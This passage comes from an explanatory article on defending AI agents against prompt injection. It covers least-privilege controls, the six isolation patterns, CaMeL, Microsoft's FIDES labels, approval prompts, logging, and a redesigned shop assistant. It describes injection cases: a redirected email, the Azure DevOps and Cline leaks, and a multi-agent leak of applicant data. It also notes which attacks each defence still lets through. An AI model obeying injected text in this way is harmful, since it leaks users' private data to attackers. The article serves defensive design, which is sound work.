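**Reaching backend systems.** Here several controls apply, each to a different part of the request:

- A database role sets what an account may do. OWASP suggests that an assistant that recommends products should have read-only access to the products table and no access to any other table.
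- Authorisation for each record checks whether this user may see this order. The application should take the user's identity from the login, because the model might pass on a false one from the conversation.
- Fixed destinations limit where a tool can send data. An email tool might write only to the address in the signed-in customer's account.
- Outbound network rules limit which addresses a machine can contact, whichever program makes the request.

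In the TicketOracle experiment, the permitted addresses were listed only in the prompt. An outbound rule would have let the machine running the tool reach the concert pages but not the administration service, even if the model had requested that service. Such rules have to be specific, because if a sandbox may contact a public file-sharing site, an attacker with an account there may be able to receive stolen data through it.

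These controls work well when the attacker is the person using the application. With indirect injection, the user may have much more access than the attacker, as the reviewer did in the Azure DevOps case. David C cites a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this principle, the reviewer's agent could not have opened the closed project while it read the outsider's proposal. The principle is harder to apply when one task requires both private data and a stranger's text.

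### Six ways to separate untrusted text from actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for such tasks. In all six, untrusted text that an agent has read must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

| Design pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the results. | Choose the wrong action from the set. |
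| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email. |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and gives an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. The application then combines the answers. | Falsify the answer for its own document. |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and calls tools. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text, and the privileged model refers to its output by a label without reading it. | Falsify what the quarantined model extracts. |
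| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools. | Change the values that the program handles. |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a request. | Influence that request, but not the wording of the reply. |

All six reduce a system's usefulness. A support assistant that selects from fixed actions can't help with a problem its developers didn't foresee. A database assistant that never reads its query results can't detect when it has answered the wrong question. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for coding agents, the agent sees only a strictly formatted list of a library's functions, without the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on.

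They conclude that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and that developers should build agents for particular applications and combine several patterns. This suits the shop, which knows roughly what its customers will ask. It is less helpful to companies that sell general assistants, whose customers want an agent that can do almost anything.

### How CaMeL works

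CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to protect a more general agent. It uses the code-then-execute pattern and builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's email address. In a dual LLM design, the privileged model never reads the notes, so an injection in them can't add a new action. But the quarantined model must extract Bob's address from the notes, and an injection could make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then follow the planned steps but send the document to the attacker.

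CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the results of tool calls in variables, and the privileged model doesn't see their contents.
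3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value of a specified type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Since Bob's address came from the notes, it is as untrusted as the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. The policy might allow emails only to known addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

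If the notes contain the attacker's address, the fifth step stops the email or asks the user about it. The interpreter checks only where the address came from and whether the policy allows it, so it doesn't have to recognise the injection.

CaMeL doesn't stop every attack. An injection in the notes could still change a summary of them, because the quarantined model writes the summary. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers little protection against direct injection. If a customer asked the shop's assistant for someone else's order, CaMeL would produce a correct plan for looking it up, and only an ownership check would block the lookup.

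#### What does CaMeL cost?

Willison quotes the CaMeL researchers as writing that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", though they also said that prompt injection was not fully solved. Tests from 2026 support the security claim but also show a major drawback. The table gives results from Ma and colleagues' comparison, with attack figures from the adaptive attacks and task completion figures from runs without attacks.

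| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced completed tasks more than any other defence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered the attack success rate by about one percentage point and the share of completed tasks by about 30 points. Few developers would accept that tradeoff on these figures alone. A better reason to use CaMeL is that rewording an injection doesn't get it past the interpreter, whereas a more persistent attacker might exceed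 the 1.8% success rate against Haiku without a defence.

The models in this test were mostly small, and CaMeL's privileged model has to write a correct program before it has seen any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) included stronger models. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This loss may therefore keep shrinking as models improve.

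These figures may understate how much CaMeL would hinder users in a real deployment, because Peters-Gill and colleagues tested only its separation of planning from untrusted data. They ran it without security policies, which they considered too arbitrary to choose for a benchmark. Policies would block more actions, including some that users wanted. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because the model has to write a whole program.

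Other deterministic defences can reduce task completion less, depending on the task. Progent limits an agent's tool calls to those allowed by a policy derived from the user's request. In Ma and colleagues' main results on AgentDojo, it lowered the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. On a second benchmark, with more open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks, the share that GPT-4o-mini completed fell from 46.7% to 6.7%.

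#### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether CaMeL still protects a system in which several agents work together. They built one with a database agent, a notification agent and an orchestrator that instructed both. CaMeL protected each agent separately.

The orchestrator asked the database agent for information about job applicants, had a quarantined model summarise it and told the notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. An injection in the database passed into the summary. The orchestrator's privileged model never read the summary, but the notification agent received it as part of its trusted instructions and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

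Such failures were rare in a larger test. Attacks on multi-agent systems succeeded 12.9% of the time on average across the five models without CaMeL, and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. All the remaining successes crossed from one agent to another in this way. When Peters-Gill and colleagues then sent data between agents separately from instructions, no attack succeeded, but the share of completed tasks on the professional benchmark fell by a further 3.2 points. The test used fixed attacks, though, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL.

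### Security labels in Microsoft's tools

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, a related approach that the company added to its Agent Framework in May as an experimental feature. FIDES gives each piece of content a label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and another for confidentiality (such as public or private). When the agent combines content, the result gets the most restrictive labels. Before a tool runs, FIDES compares the labels with the tool's policy.

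Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts public bug reports, much like the one that exposed Cline's publishing tokens. Bug reports are untrusted because anyone can write one, so once the agent has read one, FIDES blocks the tool that changes files. If an injection makes the agent read a private file, FIDES treats everything the agent has read as private and blocks the agent from posting a public comment. A similar rule on Cline's shell commands would have blocked them as soon as Claude read an issue. Cline would then have had to redesign its workflow, because sorting issues always involves reading them.

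Policies take work to write and maintain. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, connecting a new MCP server to its experimental gateway requires a description of the format of each tool's results, a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and a policy for the tool. FIDES treats content from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so forgetting a label removes protection without any warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should make "untrusted" the default. That would be safer, but would block more legitimate work until someone added the labels.

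Simple labels can also miss an attack. Microsoft worked with GitHub on labels that mark content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private repositories as trusted and private. If both projects in the Azure DevOps case had been private, labels like these might have marked the malicious proposal as trusted and let the agent copy text between the projects.

Microsoft's more detailed labels list the people who may read each item. If an agent's reply draws on two emails, it may go only to people allowed to read both. Such a label would have caught the leak, because the attacker was not on the closed project's list.

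### When should software ask a person?

CaMeL and FIDES can ask the user to approve an action that breaks a policy. This restores some of the usefulness lost to the policies, but it also brings back the approval fatigue that affects users of coding agents. Willison calls this fatigue one of CaMeL's main weaknesses and is "deeply nervous" about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Microsoft also writes that human approval scales poorly and makes people less vigilant.

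FIDES could produce many of these requests, because an agent that has read one untrusted item stays untrusted for the rest of its run unless the developer removes the item. An email assistant, for example, would become untrusted as soon as it read a message from a stranger.

Even an attentive person can approve something harmful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email may contain stolen data in characters that the screen doesn't display. A hijacked coding agent could also put a harmful step in code that the developer runs later, instead of requesting the action directly.

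Approval works best for actions that are rare, important and easy to understand, such as a payment to a new recipient. OWASP recommends it only for high-impact actions. The approval request should come from ordinary software and show the actual recipient and amount, because an injected model's description of the payment could be misleading. Microsoft suggests also showing where any untrusted data came from and who would gain access to information.

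### What can failed tool calls reveal?

Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, and their early attempts may produce failed tool calls. David C therefore advises companies to log tool use, requests to other systems and possibly the model's full input and output, and to investigate failures.

The shop can do this only if some part of its system rejects bad requests. In the original version C, a request for someone else's order succeeds and looks like any other lookup in the log. Once the lookup service checks ownership, it refuses the same request, and the shop can count the refusals. One refusal probably means a customer mistyped an order number, but forty from one account in ten minutes suggest an attack. The saved conversation would show whether the customer had asked for those orders or the requests had followed a malicious review.

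Limiting requests gives the shop more time to notice an attack. At 20 lookups an hour, one account would need more than five years to try the million possible order numbers in Sumit Shah's case, although an attacker could use several accounts. OWASP notes that logging and rate limits can reduce the damage from excessive agency but don't prevent it.

Monitoring is less effective when attackers can practise elsewhere. Khan developed the Cline injection on a copy of the company's repository, so a criminal who did the same might cause no failures in the real repository for monitoring to detect. An injection that uses only permitted actions may cause none either. Detailed logs contain customers' private conversations, so the shop has to restrict access to the logs and delete them after a reasonable time.

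### Redesigning the shop's assistant

The shop can now change all three versions of its assistant, on the assumption that an injection will sometimes succeed.

In version A, which only chats, the developers remove anything from the system prompt that they wouldn't publish, leave refund decisions to the refund system, and keep replies in plain text.

A malicious product review could contain a fake customer service number for an assistant to pass on to users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a map-reduce design for assistants that use product reviews. A separate model without tools reads each review and returns only ratings in fixed categories, such as price and ease of use. Ordinary software checks the format and adds up the ratings. The assistant sees only the totals, so the phone number can't reach it. An attacker can still give a product top marks in every category, but could have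 done that with an ordinary fake review.

A customer might also copy an injection from another website and paste it into the chat. The shop can reduce the harm with software that removes any phone number or web address from a reply unless it is on the shop's own list. This won't catch every disguised number.

In version B, a fixed calculator replaces the scripts, and the model supplies only the parcel's measurements. If some parcels are too unusual for the calculator, the shop can keep the scripts but run them in a sandbox with no network connection, passwords or customer files, and set a time limit for each run.

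Version C needs the most work. The model supplies only an order number, and the lookup service adds the customer's identity from the login. Customers without an account receive a one-time code at the email address on the order. The database role can only read orders, and the service returns the delivery status without the address or payment details. If a customer wants to cancel an order, the assistant opens the order page, where the customer presses the cancel button. The assistant receives only the ratings from reviews, as in version A.

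The table shows the harm that remains if an injection succeeds after these changes.

| What the attacker wants | Version A: chat only | Version B: delivery costs | Version C: order lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override the system prompt | Off-topic or false replies in the attacker's own chat, which could embarrass the shop if published. | As in A, plus a wrong delivery quote. | As in A. |
| Run code | None. | None with the calculator. Sandboxed scripts could waste computing time, or do more if the sandbox has a flaw. | None, unless the lookup software has a flaw of its own. |
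| Reach backend systems | None. | None with the calculator. A script would first have to escape the sandbox. | The delivery status of the attacker's own orders, or of a victim's if the attacker controls that customer's account or email. |
| Mislead another customer | Unfair product ratings, or false answers if the customer pastes in the attacker's text. | As in A. | As in A, but the false answers could include the customer's real delivery status. |

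The shop's customers lose some convenience. They have to sign in or enter a code to track a parcel, and they have to cancel orders themselves. The assistant can tell them that buyers rated a suitcase poorly for durability, but not that the handle broke on the second trip, because that detail was in the text of a review.
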